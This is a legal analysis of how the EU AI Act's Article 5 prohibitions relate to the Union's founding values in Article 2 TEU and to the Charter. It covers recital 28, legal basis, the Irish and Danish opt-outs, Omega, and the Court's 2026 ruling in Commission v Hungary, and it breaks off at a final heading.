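# The EU AI Act's prohibitions and the Union's founding values: the argument from Article 2 TEU, its limits, and what it means for enforcement

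## Background: the Union's values, the Charter and the ten prohibitions

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It applies to companies and public bodies, and most of it sets conditions under which they may sell and use AI systems, but Article 5 bans certain practices. The list has had ten entries since 2 December 2026 and includes social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them unfairly as a result) and manipulation that causes serious harm. The lawmakers justify these bans in recital 28 by saying that such practices contradict fundamental rights and the Union's values, including human dignity and freedom.

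Article 2 TEU lists the Union's values without defining them. The bans are specific enough that a company can be fined for breaking one, but much of their wording is vague ("significant harm", "unjustified or disproportionate" treatment), and somebody has to decide what it covers. Whether the values help with that decision depends on how they support the bans. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere have mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. An appeal to dignity in such a document has no legal penalty attached, but in the AI Act it supports bans that carry the law's largest fines.

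### The values in Article 2

The Union has two main treaties. The Treaty on European Union (TEU) sets out its aims and institutions, and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sets out its powers and procedures. Article 2 TEU, in the consolidated text of the European Union (2008), names the values on which the Union rests: respect for "human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law" and human rights, including the rights of people who belong to minorities. A second sentence describes these values as common to the member states, in a society where "pluralism, non-discrimination, tolerance, justice, solidarity and equality between women and men prevail". Some lawyers count those six as values too. The dispute matters little for the AI Act's bans, since recital 28 takes its values only from the first sentence.

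Article 2 imposes no duties on companies and sets no penalties. The treaty's remedy is a separate procedure, in Article 7 TEU, against a member state that seriously and persistently breaches the values. The European Parliament's *The Protection of Article 2 TEU Values in the EU* (2024) records the procedure's first use, against Poland and Hungary. Boekestein (2022) complained in *Making Do With What We Have* that the Union still lacked a dedicated mechanism that worked.

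### Five kinds of text and their legal force

The treaty values rank at the top of the legal order but are worded in very general terms. The Charter of Fundamental Rights has had the same rank as the treaties since 2009 and is much more precise. It lists individual rights, with separate articles on private life, data protection, non-discrimination and the rights of the child.

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds people and companies in every member state without a national law to repeat it. It ranks below the treaties and the Charter and must comply with them. The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, can strike it down if it does not.

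Every regulation opens with recitals, numbered statements of the reasons for it. Recitals guide interpretation but create no obligations by themselves, so nobody can breach recital 28. Guidelines have even less legal weight. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) (the Guidelines) contain 135 pages of explanation and examples, and a company's lawyer will open them first. But the European Commission, the Union's executive, states in them that they are non-binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

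The Union can pass a law only where a treaty article gives it the power to, and that article is called the law's legal basis. The legal basis of the bans is in the TFEU, not in Article 2 TEU. According to the European Commission, most of them rest on Article 114 TFEU, which lets the Union harmonise national rules for the sake of its internal market. Article 16 TFEU, on data protection, supports the rules on three police uses of AI: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and individual crime prediction.

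The Union's values are common to all member states, but Ireland and Denmark have old opt-outs that cover some laws passed under Article 16. Ireland may therefore decide not to apply the ban on live facial recognition by police, and Denmark may decide not to apply the Article 16 bans in full. These opt-outs would be hard to explain if the bans drew their legal force from Article 2 itself.

### When the Charter binds, and how a law may limit a right

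Under Article 51, the Charter always binds the Union's institutions and bodies, but it binds member states "only when they are implementing Union law". The official explanations, which the Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reproduces in *Article 51*, add that the Charter gives the Union no new powers. Like Article 2 TEU, the Charter therefore cannot serve as a legal basis for a ban.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Field of Application of the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2021) summarises the main judgments on when the Charter applies. In *Ledra Advertising* (2016), bank depositors in Cyprus challenged a rescue programme that the Commission had helped to negotiate under a treaty outside the framework of EU law. The Court held that the Charter bound the Commission even there, though it did not bind the states. In *Åkerberg Fransson* (2013), Sweden had penalised a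 man for false tax declarations, partly about value added tax. Because EU law obliges states to collect that tax, the Court treated the penalties as implementing EU law and applied the Charter to them. In *Julián Hernández* (2014), by contrast, the Court held that a Spanish scheme for paying wages to dismissed workers did not implement EU law merely because it fell in an area where the Union has powers.

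Under these principles, a national authority must respect the Charter when it enforces Article 5, because it is applying an EU regulation. An intelligence service that uses an AI system exclusively for national security falls outside the AI Act, and the Charter applies to it only if another EU rule governs what it does.

Article 51 does not address the Charter to private companies. The Court has allowed people to rely on a few Charter rights against private employers, but in general a person who thinks a company's software offends their dignity cannot sue on the Charter alone. Much of what Article 5 adds comes from turning standards addressed to public authorities into duties for those who supply an AI system (providers) or use it professionally (deployers).

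Most Charter rights can be limited under the conditions in Article 52(1) (European Union, 2012). A limitation must have a basis in law and "respect the essence" of the right, meaning that some core of the right must survive. It must also be proportionate, which means it must be necessary and genuinely directed at an objective of general interest or at protecting the rights of others.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), for example, the Court reviewed a directive that obliged telephone and internet companies to store records of who had contacted whom, when and from where. The Court found the essence of the right to private life intact, because the companies did not store the content of messages, and it accepted the fight against serious crime as a proper objective. But it declared the directive invalid because the duty to store covered practically everybody, suspected or not, and so went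 further than necessary.

*Limits on Limitations*, an article on the "essence" condition, urges courts to check whether a measure respects the essence of a right before they assess proportionality. No public benefit can justify a measure that destroys the core of a right, and a court that starts with proportionality may never notice that the core has been destroyed.

Dignity fits awkwardly into this scheme. Article 1 of the Charter reads: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." The official explanations to that article add that dignity must be respected even where a law restricts another right. Privacy and data protection can be traded against crime prevention or economic growth within the limits of Article 52(1), but on the natural reading dignity cannot. An exception to a ban that protects privacy is therefore ordinary law-making and need only be proportionate,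 while an exception to a ban that protects dignity must be justified by showing why the excepted cases do not violate dignity at all.

The same test applies to the bans themselves, because a ban restricts the people who want to sell or use the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans. In its recitals, the lawmakers conceded that both interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and defended the interference in the terms of Article 52(1).

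### The bans within the four risk levels

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It leaves systems with minimal or no risk alone, apart from encouraging voluntary codes of conduct. Providers of systems with a transparency risk, such as chatbots, must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine. High-risk systems, such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications, are lawful if they meet a long set of requirements. The prohibitions cover the top level, "unacceptable risk".

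For the top risk level, the lawmakers assessed the risk themselves for every case, so a company cannot argue that its own social scoring system is unusually well run. The Commission can add uses to one of the high-risk lists by its own decision, within limits, but only the Parliament and the Council of national ministers can amend the prohibitions in Article 5, by passing a new law.

The Act bans practices rather than technologies, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses. Software that infers emotions from a face is illegal in an office or a school, unless it serves a medical or safety purpose. In most other places, the same software is classed as high-risk rather than banned.

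| Article 5(1) | What the Act bans | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating or deceiving people so as to distort their behaviour, where significant harm results or is reasonably likely | 2 February 2025 |
| (b) | Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect | 2 February 2025 |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | 2 February 2025 |
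| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage | 2 February 2025 |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| (g) | Using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | 2 February 2025 |
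| (h) | Live remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement, with listed exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| (ba) | Making realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent | 2 December 2026 |
| (bb) | Making child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a right to do so (in a criminal investigation, for example) | 2 December 2026 |

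Nearly all the bans cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. The ban on live biometric identification covers only use, so a company may still sell such a system to a police force. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public web page on the law, lists nine prohibited practices instead of ten because it treats the two newest as one.

*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) divides the prohibitions into absolute and relative ones. As *Chapter II*, an online commentary, notes, no assessment, documentation or consent can make a practice lawful once a ban applies. But several bans have the relevant justification built into their definition. Consent takes an intimate image outside ban (ba), and a police force that wants to use live facial recognition under one of the exceptions in (h) needs an impact assessment and, as a rule, prior authorisation.

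### How the bans came into force

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but began to apply in stages, starting with the first eight bans on 2 February 2025. The Commission published its Guidelines two days later. For six months, there were no fines for breaking the bans and no authorities to enforce them. The bans still had direct effect, so a person affected by a prohibited system could ask a national court for an injunction.

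The rules on national authorities and fines followed on 2 August 2025. The Guidelines give August 2025 for governance, enforcement and penalties together, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) puts the start of enforcement at 2 August 2026 and adds that states were still designating their authorities in May of that year. The two documents are probably referring to different chapters of the Act, the Guidelines to those on authorities and penalties and the Report to the one on market surveillance, which includes powers to investigate. About a year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action under them.

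The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its main purpose was to simplify the Act, and it postponed the central requirements for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028. It also added the two bans on sexual material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

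The postponement makes the outcome of borderline cases matter more. A system that falls just outside a ban will often count as high-risk, and the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Other laws, especially on data protection, still apply.

A great deal can depend on how an authority or a court reads a few words in Article 5, and the Union's values are an obvious argument for either side. Appealing to them can mean several things. It may mean that lawmakers banned the practice because they thought it incompatible with dignity or equality, or that unclear words should be given the meaning that best protects the value. The European Commission also uses the values to decide what to ban next. Under its 2026 report, a new prohibition requires that the practice undermine EU values or Charter rights and that existing law leave a gap. A much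 more ambitious claim is that a state which tolerates the practice violates Article 2 itself. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a value may explain why a ban exists without helping a judge decide a particular case. When someone says that a ban "rests on" a value, which of these claims is true, and what does it mean for whoever has to apply the ban?

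## Recital 28: how the Act derives its bans from values

The lawmakers give their general reason for the bans in recital 28, which is only two sentences long. In the first, the European Parliament and Council of the EU, in the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), warn that people can misuse AI for "manipulative, exploitative and social control practices". In the second, they call such practices "particularly harmful and abusive" and conclude that the law should prohibit them "because they contradict" the Union's values and the fundamental rights in the Charter. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

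1. AI gives people new and powerful means of manipulating, exploiting or controlling others.
2. Using AI in these ways contradicts human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law, as well as rights in the Charter.
3. No safeguard, such as better data or human supervision, removes the contradiction.
4. The law should therefore ban these practices instead of setting conditions for them.

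The recital does not contain the claim about safeguards, but the argument depends on it. Software that sorts job applications can also discriminate and so undermine equality, yet the Act allows companies to sell it if they meet the requirements for high-risk systems. A reason is needed why requirements are enough for that software but not for social scoring. *Prohibited AI Practices* (García Majado, 2025) describes the banned practices as those that nobody can use without putting the Union's fundamental rights and values at risk. This does not fully explain the difference, because many high-risk systems also put them at risk.

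The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, goes further on its web page *Prohibited practices*, saying that the banned practices "inherently violate" rights and values. It also says that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. The two statements are consistent if the assessment concerns only whether a practice falls under a ban, not whether a banned practice might be acceptable.

Recital 28 lists the values together, but the claim that safeguards cannot make a practice acceptable is more convincing for some values than for others. Dignity, unlike privacy, does not seem to allow for limitations, so the claim follows almost immediately for a practice that really violates dignity. A practice that interferes only with privacy might become acceptable with enough safeguards.

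The lawmakers are more cautious in the recitals on individual bans. They write in recital 31 that social scoring "may violate" dignity, and in recital 29 they justify the ban on manipulation largely by the danger of significant harm. They give no reason in recital 30 for banning the use of biometric data to infer people's race or beliefs. In recital 33, they accept that a public interest sometimes "outweighs the risks" of live facial recognition by police. The Council of the EU's own lawyers concluded in their *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2022) that this last rule is a prohibition in form but a strict set of conditions in substance. The four-step argument therefore fits social scoring fairly well and live facial recognition hardly at all.

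The Act also contains a second rationale for the bans, which is part of the trouble. In recital 26, the lawmakers present the bans as the top of a scale, on which the rules become stricter with "the intensity and scope of the risks". Unlike risk, a contradiction with human dignity, as recital 28 describes it, is not a matter of degree.

### The wording beside Article 2 TEU

Recital 28 refers to "Union values" without citing a treaty article. The lawmakers cite Article 2 TEU in recital 6, where they call it "vital" that AI and its regulation develop in accordance with the values in that article, the rights and freedoms in the treaties, and the Charter. Linking the bans to Article 2 therefore requires reading the two recitals together. That seems sound, since "Union values" can hardly mean different things within one law. But recital 6 concerns AI regulation in general and does not mention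 the bans, and in recital 2 the lawmakers instead describe the Union's values as enshrined in the Charter.

All five values in recital 28 also appear in the first sentence of Article 2, but the recital puts equality before democracy rather than after it. The recital's order matches the preamble of the Charter, which lists dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity as values and then democracy and the rule of law as principles. This may be a coincidence, but the recital goes on to cite the fundamental rights in the Charter, with four examples: non-discrimination, data protection, privacy and the rights of the child. Article 2 instead continues with human rights, including those of minorities.

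Recital 28's list drops Article 2's reference to minorities, though recital 29 includes ethnic and religious minorities among the people who could easily be exploited through manipulation. Recital 31, on social scoring, refers to "the values of equality and justice", and justice comes from the second sentence of Article 2. So the lawmakers did not rely only on the first sentence when they wrote about values.

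The shift towards the Charter makes cases easier to argue, because courts have decided many disputes about privacy and data protection that a lawyer can compare with a new AI system. A lawyer who argues only that the system contradicts freedom has much less to compare it with.

### From the 2019 expert group to the 2024 text

In June 2018, the Commission set up the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published ethics guidelines in April 2019. Gasparotti and Hoffmann explain in *Ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI"* that the group started from the rights and values in the treaties and the Charter, derived four ethical principles from them, and turned the principles into seven requirements, such as transparency and human oversight. In recital 27, the lawmakers credit this work and explain human oversight partly in terms of dignity and personal autonomy. But the seven requirements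 describe good AI and do not list practices to ban.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI called for a ban in its second document, *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). ALLAI, in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, picked out fifteen of the group's more than 100 recommendations and listed a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals first. The digital rights organisation Access Now, in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, welcomed that recommendation and the call for criteria for "red lines", but complained that the document's overriding aim was to get companies and governments to adopt AI as quickly as possible. In recital 1 of the Act, the lawmakers likewise aim both to promote the uptake of AI and to protect people from it.

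*Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021*, a French blog post, reproduces a draft of the law that leaked shortly before the Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The draft would have banned manipulative, addictive, social control and indiscriminate surveillance practices "as contravening the Union values", and it listed those values in nearly the words of Article 2, leaving out equality. Three recitals later, it allowed public authorities to use some of the same practices to protect public security, subject to appropriate safeguards. Judging by the order of the recitals, this exemption covered manipulation and mass surveillance but not social scoring. It is hard to see how safeguards could make manipulation by the police compatible with human dignity if manipulation by a company contravenes it.

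The published proposal dropped that exemption. It also replaced the general ban on indiscriminate surveillance with a narrower ban, subject to three exceptions, on live facial recognition by police. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal describes only "certain particularly harmful AI practices" as contravening Union values, and lists the facial recognition rules separately as "specific restrictions and safeguards". The Commission therefore did not initially use the argument from values for every item in Article 5.

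Recital 28 is almost identical to recital 15 of the proposal, which EU Monitor reproduces in *Considerations on COM(2021)206*. The negotiators added "and abusive" and replaced "Union fundamental rights" with a reference to the rights in the Charter.

| | Article 2 TEU | Leaked draft (2021) | Proposal (2021) | Recital 28 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity, freedom, democracy, rule of law | All four | All four | All four | All four |
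| Equality | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rights | Human rights | Human rights | Union fundamental rights | Charter rights |
| Examples of rights | Minority rights | None | Non-discrimination, data protection, privacy, children's rights | The same four as in the proposal |

This general reason barely changed, but the list of bans grew from four entries in the proposal to eight in the Act. The proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) extended that ban to private companies. Someone who had read only recital 15 in April 2021 could not have predicted these additions or ruled them out. The values explain why the lawmakers wanted a list of bans, but political negotiation decided much of what went on it.

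### The power to pass the bans

The main legal objection to the argument from values is that the bans' legal basis is in the TFEU, not Article 2 TEU. A stronger recital could not have changed this. As the Council's lawyers explain, the choice of legal basis must follow objective criteria that a court can review, in particular the law's aim and content, and not an institution's beliefs about the law's objective. A law with two purposes takes the legal basis of the main one. It may have two legal bases only in exceptional cases, where the purposes are inseparable and neither is secondary.

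The Court of Justice limited the Union's power under Article 114 in its *Tobacco Advertising* judgment of 2000. A law under this article must genuinely aim to improve the conditions for the internal market. Obstacles to trade must exist or be likely to emerge, and the law must help to remove or prevent them. Differences between national rules that might conceivably hamper trade are not enough. The Court annulled a directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising, partly because banning advertisements on ashtrays and parasols did nothing to help trade.

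In the same judgment, the Court also held that once a law meets these conditions, public health may be a decisive factor in what lawmakers put into it. In *Swedish Match* (2004), it accepted that a harmonising law may ban a product altogether, in that case snus, a tobacco that users place under the lip. By analogy, concern for human dignity can be a decisive factor in which AI practices the Union bans, provided that the Act really serves the internal market.

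The Commission argued in its memorandum that the Act serves the internal market. Some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and different rules in each state would split the market and leave companies unsure of the law. The Council's lawyers agreed that the main objective was the internal market. They relied on a 2019 judgment in which the Court upheld stricter EU firearms rules under the same treaty article, even though lawmakers also wanted to protect the public from terrorism and crime. In recital 176, the lawmakers describe the Act's objective as improving the internal market and promoting AI while ensuring a high level of protection for fundamental rights.

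This defence is stronger for the Act as a whole than for each ban. The Commission's argument in the memorandum was about national AI rules in general and cited no conflicting national laws on social scoring or manipulation. A critic of those bans could compare them with the ban on advertising on parasols. The likely answer is that the bans belong to a package. A state has less reason to keep out AI systems from other states if it knows the worst practices are illegal everywhere, and the Act guarantees free movement for systems that comply with it.

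The proposal used Article 16 TFEU as a legal basis only for live facial recognition, but the lawmakers used it for all three police uses of AI. The Council's lawyers thought adding this legal basis was justified because the restrictions on live facial recognition protect personal data, and this purpose was inseparable from the Act's market purpose.

### The Irish and Danish opt-outs

The use of Article 16 brought in the Irish and Danish opt-outs. Under recital 40, Ireland is not bound by the ban on live facial recognition by police, the ban on using crime prediction systems, or the ban on biometric categorisation as far as it concerns police and judicial cooperation. This applies only where Ireland has also stayed out of the EU rules on the relevant type of cooperation. Recital 41 gives Denmark the same exemptions without this condition. The law firm William Fry notes in *Ireland's AI Act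 Exemptions* that Ireland can opt in or stay out case by case.

For crime prediction, the opt-outs cover only the use of a system. The ban on selling one is based on Article 114 and applies in both countries. As the recitals are worded, a company may not supply the Danish police with software that predicts crimes from personality traits alone, but the Act does not require Denmark to stop its police from using it.

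The two countries secured these exceptions in protocols with the same rank as the treaties. A government can agree that a practice is wrong and still insist that the ban come from its own parliament, so the opt-outs do not show that the values are irrelevant. But it is awkward for the lawmakers to describe a practice as contradicting human dignity and then leave two member states free to permit it.

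### Omega: dignity as a reason to restrict trade

The *Omega* case (C-36/02) is a good reply to the further objection that a law about the internal market is the wrong place for human dignity. Omega, a German company, ran a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where customers fired laser devices modelled on sub-machine guns at sensory tags, some of them on other players' jackets. The city's police authority forbade games in which people played at killing each other. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Omega had imported the concept from a company in the United Kingdom, where such games were legal, so the order restricted trade in services between two member states.

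The European Court of Justice accepted the order. According to its press release, *Community Law Does Not Preclude the Prohibition Imposed in Germany* (2004), the "affront to human dignity" justified restricting the freedom to provide services. The Court recognised dignity as a general principle of Community law, and it did not matter that the United Kingdom saw nothing wrong with the game. The Court also found the order proportionate because the authority had banned only the version with human targets.

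*Omega* helps defenders of the AI Act because it establishes that dignity can outweigh a market freedom even where nobody has suffered physical or financial harm. It also helps explain why dignity and Article 114 go together. If Germany may ban a service to protect dignity and another state may allow it, the result is a lawful obstacle to trade. Only a common rule can remove that obstacle, and Article 114 exists to allow such rules.

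But the case does not show that the Union can legislate on the basis of dignity. Germany already had the power to ban the game and only needed to justify restricting trade, which it did by relying on dignity as its own constitution protects it. The Union has only the powers that the treaties give it. The Court also let the two countries keep disagreeing, whereas the AI Act imposes one answer on all member states.

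This uniformity can also work against dignity. According to recital 1, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. If the authorities in Bonn wanted to forbid a degrading AI game today, they would first have to check whether the Act allowed it. They might still rely on a general public order law, since recital 9 preserves some national laws that are not specific to AI and pursue other legitimate aims, but a ban specifically on the AI game would be much harder to defend.

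### Product law and rights law

Scholars noticed this combination of market rules and fundamental rights as soon as the proposal appeared. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) traced much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 decision that serves as a template for EU product safety laws. They thought many information lawyers would find the structure unfamiliar, and that it had significant consequences for what member states could still do themselves. The Council's lawyers compared the requirements for high-risk systems with the EU's rules on machinery and medical devices. Smuha also regards the finished Act as essentially product safety legislation.

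Laws of this kind normally protect health and safety. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the Act's addition of fundamental rights as unprecedented among such laws and suggests that its two legal bases may explain why it combines these aims.

Critics worry that rights cannot be treated like product safety. A saw can go on sale once a guard has reduced accidents to a level that society tolerates, but it would be strange to say that a scoring system violates the dignity of a tolerable number of people. Smuha and colleagues (2021), in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, welcomed the proposal's bans but argued that the proposal failed to treat fundamental rights as claims with a special moral and legal status. Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, takes a more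 favourable view of the Act, in which rights serve as legal thresholds and trigger procedures, such as the assessment of a system's effects on people's rights that most deployers of high-risk systems must carry out. Even so, the *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) finds it unclear how authorities should balance innovation against fundamental rights.

The criticism is most convincing for high-risk systems, where the Act relies on requirements and documentation to keep risks acceptable. The bans come closer to what the critics want, because a company cannot make social scoring legal by documenting it well. But Article 5 still resembles product law in places. Manipulation, for instance, is illegal only if it causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, although a person manipulated without such harm might feel just as disrespected.

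Another trace is that Article 5 applies only to AI systems. Under recital 12, software that merely carries out rules written entirely by people does not count as one. A town council that ranked its residents with a points table drawn up by its staff could treat them as unfairly as a council that used machine learning, and would insult their dignity just as much, but the Act would ban only the second council's system. Recital 28 partly explains this difference, since the lawmakers were worried about "novel and powerful tools", and a points table is not novel or powerful. Still, the values cannot explain the scope of the bans without some further claim about what is special about AI.

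### Four meanings of "rest on"

The claim that the bans rest on the Union's values can mean four things, and whether it is true depends on which is meant. It is false in the most literal sense, that the values gave the Union the power to pass the bans, because that power came from Articles 114 and 16 TFEU.

The values were, however, the lawmakers' reason for the bans. They wrote "because" in recital 28, and they had kept that explanation almost unchanged since the 2021 proposal. The reason is incomplete, since it leaves out the claim about safeguards and does not determine which practices belong on the list. For live facial recognition, it also competes with another reason, because the lawmakers openly said they were balancing interests.

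The text also supports using the values to interpret the Act, within limits. In recital 2, the lawmakers ask for the Act to be applied in accordance with the Union's values, but the Court of Justice has held since the 1990s that a recital cannot justify departing from the article itself. A judge may consider equality when deciding whether a social score led to "disproportionate" treatment, but may not extend the ban to the council's points table, however degrading it is, because the definition of an AI system excludes it. Recital 2 also mentions innovation and employment, so companies can cite it in favour of a narrower reading of a ban.

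Recital 28 does not support the remaining claim, that the values are a standard of review under which a court could condemn a law or a government. Courts can already test the AI Act against the Charter, but they can do so because of the Charter's rank, with or without recital 28. Neither recital 28 nor recital 6 gives anybody a remedy against a member state that tolerates a practice contrary to dignity. Such a remedy would have to come from Article 2 TEU itself, which the Court of Justice had to interpret in *Commission v Hungary*.

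## Commission v Hungary: when a founding value is itself enforceable

On 21 April 2026, in *Commission v Hungary* (C-769/22), the Court of Justice held for the first time that a member state had breached Article 2 TEU itself, not just a more specific rule. The case concerned a Hungarian law that kept material about gay and transgender people away from children. To decide it, the Court had to determine whether judges can apply a founding value directly and what it takes to violate human dignity. Both answers affect how much the founding values can contribute to an argument about the AI Act.

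### The Hungarian law and the three layers of the case

The Hungarian parliament passed the law in June 2021. Its title referred to stricter measures against convicted paedophiles and amendments to protect children, and it changed the country's rules on child protection, advertising, the media and public education. The new rules banned or restricted giving minors content that promoted or portrayed homosexuality, gender reassignment or a gender identity different from the sex assigned at birth. Television channels could show programmes centred on these subjects only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. As Martín Rodríguez (2026) stresses in *La historia interminable de los valores europeos*, the rules covered depictions of the ordinary daily lives of gay and transgender people rather than targeting pornography, so a documentary about a sex change could air only at night.

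The Commission brought an infringement action, which asks the Court to declare that a member state has broken EU law. De Groot (2026), in *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values*, dates the application to December 2022 and the hearing to November 2024. The Court sat as the Full Court, its largest formation, which it reserves for cases of exceptional importance. According to Río Santos (2026), in *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable*, sixteen member states and the European Parliament supported the Commission, more than in any earlier infringement action.

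The Commission won on every point. Its main complaint alleged breaches of EU rules on the market for services, then of the Charter, and then of Article 2 TEU. The order matters because the Charter applied only through the market rules. Those rules covered Hungary's law because it restricted broadcasters, advertisers and online services from other member states. A further claim, about access to sex offenders' criminal records, concerned data protection, and the Court treated it separately from the values.

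On the market rules, the Court accepted that member states have some freedom to decide what is harmful to children. But they must respect the Charter's ban on discrimination, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest April 2026* (2026) explains. Hungary restricted programmes about gay and transgender people but not equivalent programmes about heterosexual people, and it assumed that any portrayal of gay or transgender people would harm children, whatever it showed. The Court held that this undermined the essence of the right not to suffer discrimination, so not even the welfare of children could justify it.

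The Court separately found that the same measures breached the Charter rights to private life, freedom of expression and human dignity.

### Stigma and invisibility as violations of dignity

De Groot notes that the Court had never before found a breach of Article 1 of the Charter, which protects human dignity. In *Omega*, Germany had relied on dignity to defend a restriction on trade, whereas here the Court found that Hungary had violated it.

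The Court reasoned that the law stigmatised and marginalised a minority solely because of its members' gender identity or sexual orientation, and that the law's title linked them with convicted paedophiles. It also found that the law treated people who belong to a pluralist society as a threat to that society, which created or reinforced their social "invisibility". Río Santos considers the point about invisibility the most original in the judgment, because it treats removing a group from public view as a harm in itself. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, had reasoned similarly in cases against Russia and Lithuania.

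Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta had proposed a different route to the same result. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who gives the judges a non-binding opinion on how to decide a case. In her opinion, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) published ten months before the judgment, she argued that a state violates dignity whenever it restricts, without justification, a right that expresses dignity more concretely, such as private life. On that view, a lawyer must first win on privacy or discrimination, and the finding on dignity follows automatically and adds very little. The Court's version is more useful because it describes a state branding people as dangerous and pushing them out of sight, which are facts a lawyer can look for in another case.

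### The threshold in paragraph 551

Hungary argued that Article 2 creates no obligations of its own and that only the political procedure in Article 7 TEU can deal with breaches. The Court disagreed on both points. Respect for the values is a condition for joining the Union under Article 49 TEU, and a state cannot discard them after joining. The Court also relied on the wording of Article 2 and on notes by its drafters, who wanted states to be able to recognise their obligations. On Article 7, the Court found that nothing in the treaties excludes Article 2 from its general task of ensuring that states observe the law.

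But the Court held in paragraph 551 that only "manifest and particularly serious breaches" of one or more values can lead to a finding against a state in an infringement action. Breaches of several Charter rights may indicate such a breach, but they are not enough by themselves. Armin von Bogdandy and Luke Dimitrios Spieker explain why in *The Red Lines of European Society* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). If every violation of a fundamental right also violated Article 2, the Commission could avoid the Charter's limits by pleading Article 2 instead.

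The Court's application to Hungary is brief. In paragraph 554, the Court repeated its findings that the law stigmatised gay and transgender people and associated them with paedophilia, which suggested that they were a fundamental threat to society and could encourage hatred of them. In paragraph 555, it held that such treatment is contrary to dignity, equality and respect for human rights, including minority rights. In paragraph 556, it concluded that the breach was manifest and particularly serious and that the law therefore conflicted with the "very identity" of the Union.

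The Court did not say which facts made the breach manifest or what made it particularly serious rather than merely serious. Río Santos identifies three features that together made the law meet the threshold: the same discriminatory premise in four areas of law, the lack of any scientific basis for that premise, and the slur in the law's title. It is unclear how many of these features a future law could lack and still breach Article 2.

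### Ćapeta's test: has the state negated a value?

Ćapeta also thought that Article 2 sets "red lines" that states may not cross, but she drew them differently. In her view, a state crosses one when it negates a value, meaning that it rejects the value itself and that this rejection is the root cause of the other breaches. The number and seriousness of the breaches are only evidence of that negation.

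Ćapeta gave examples of cases that would not breach Article 2. A state that forbade people to use copyrighted works in political speech without the author's permission would be giving property more weight than free expression. The Union might later require a different balance, but the state would not be denying that free expression matters to democracy. In *Max-Planck*, the Court found that German rules on paying workers for unused holiday breached the essence of the right to paid leave. But Ćapeta thought Germany had not breached Article 2, because it had misunderstood the right without rejecting the value behind it. She thought Hungary had breached it, because states may disagree about how to achieve equality for gay and transgender people, but not about whether these people deserve equal respect. If the law had been about skin colour or religion, she added, the negation of equality would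 have been obvious.

The two tests give the same result for Hungary but could give different results elsewhere. A minor local rule that openly treated one religious group as inferior would negate equality, yet its effects might be too small to count as particularly serious. A badly designed surveillance law could violate the privacy of millions even though the government that passed it sincerely valued privacy. Ćapeta's test explains why some breaches are different in kind, but it is hard to apply because a court has to determine a state's attitude to a value, and governments rarely say openly that they reject equality.

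Lucia Serena Rossi, a former judge of the Court, reads the judgment as basing the test on the scale of the violation rather than on whether a value has been negated. In *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU*, an analysis for the Swedish research institute SIEPS, she proposes three conditions: a clear regression in the protection of the values, violations on a significant scale, and a significant impact on society. On her reading, Article 2 is for structural rules that cause systematic violations, not for a single case of discrimination, though such a case may breach the Charter. These conditions are Rossi's, not the Court's, and are more specific than anything in paragraph 551.

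### Are the values too vague for a court?

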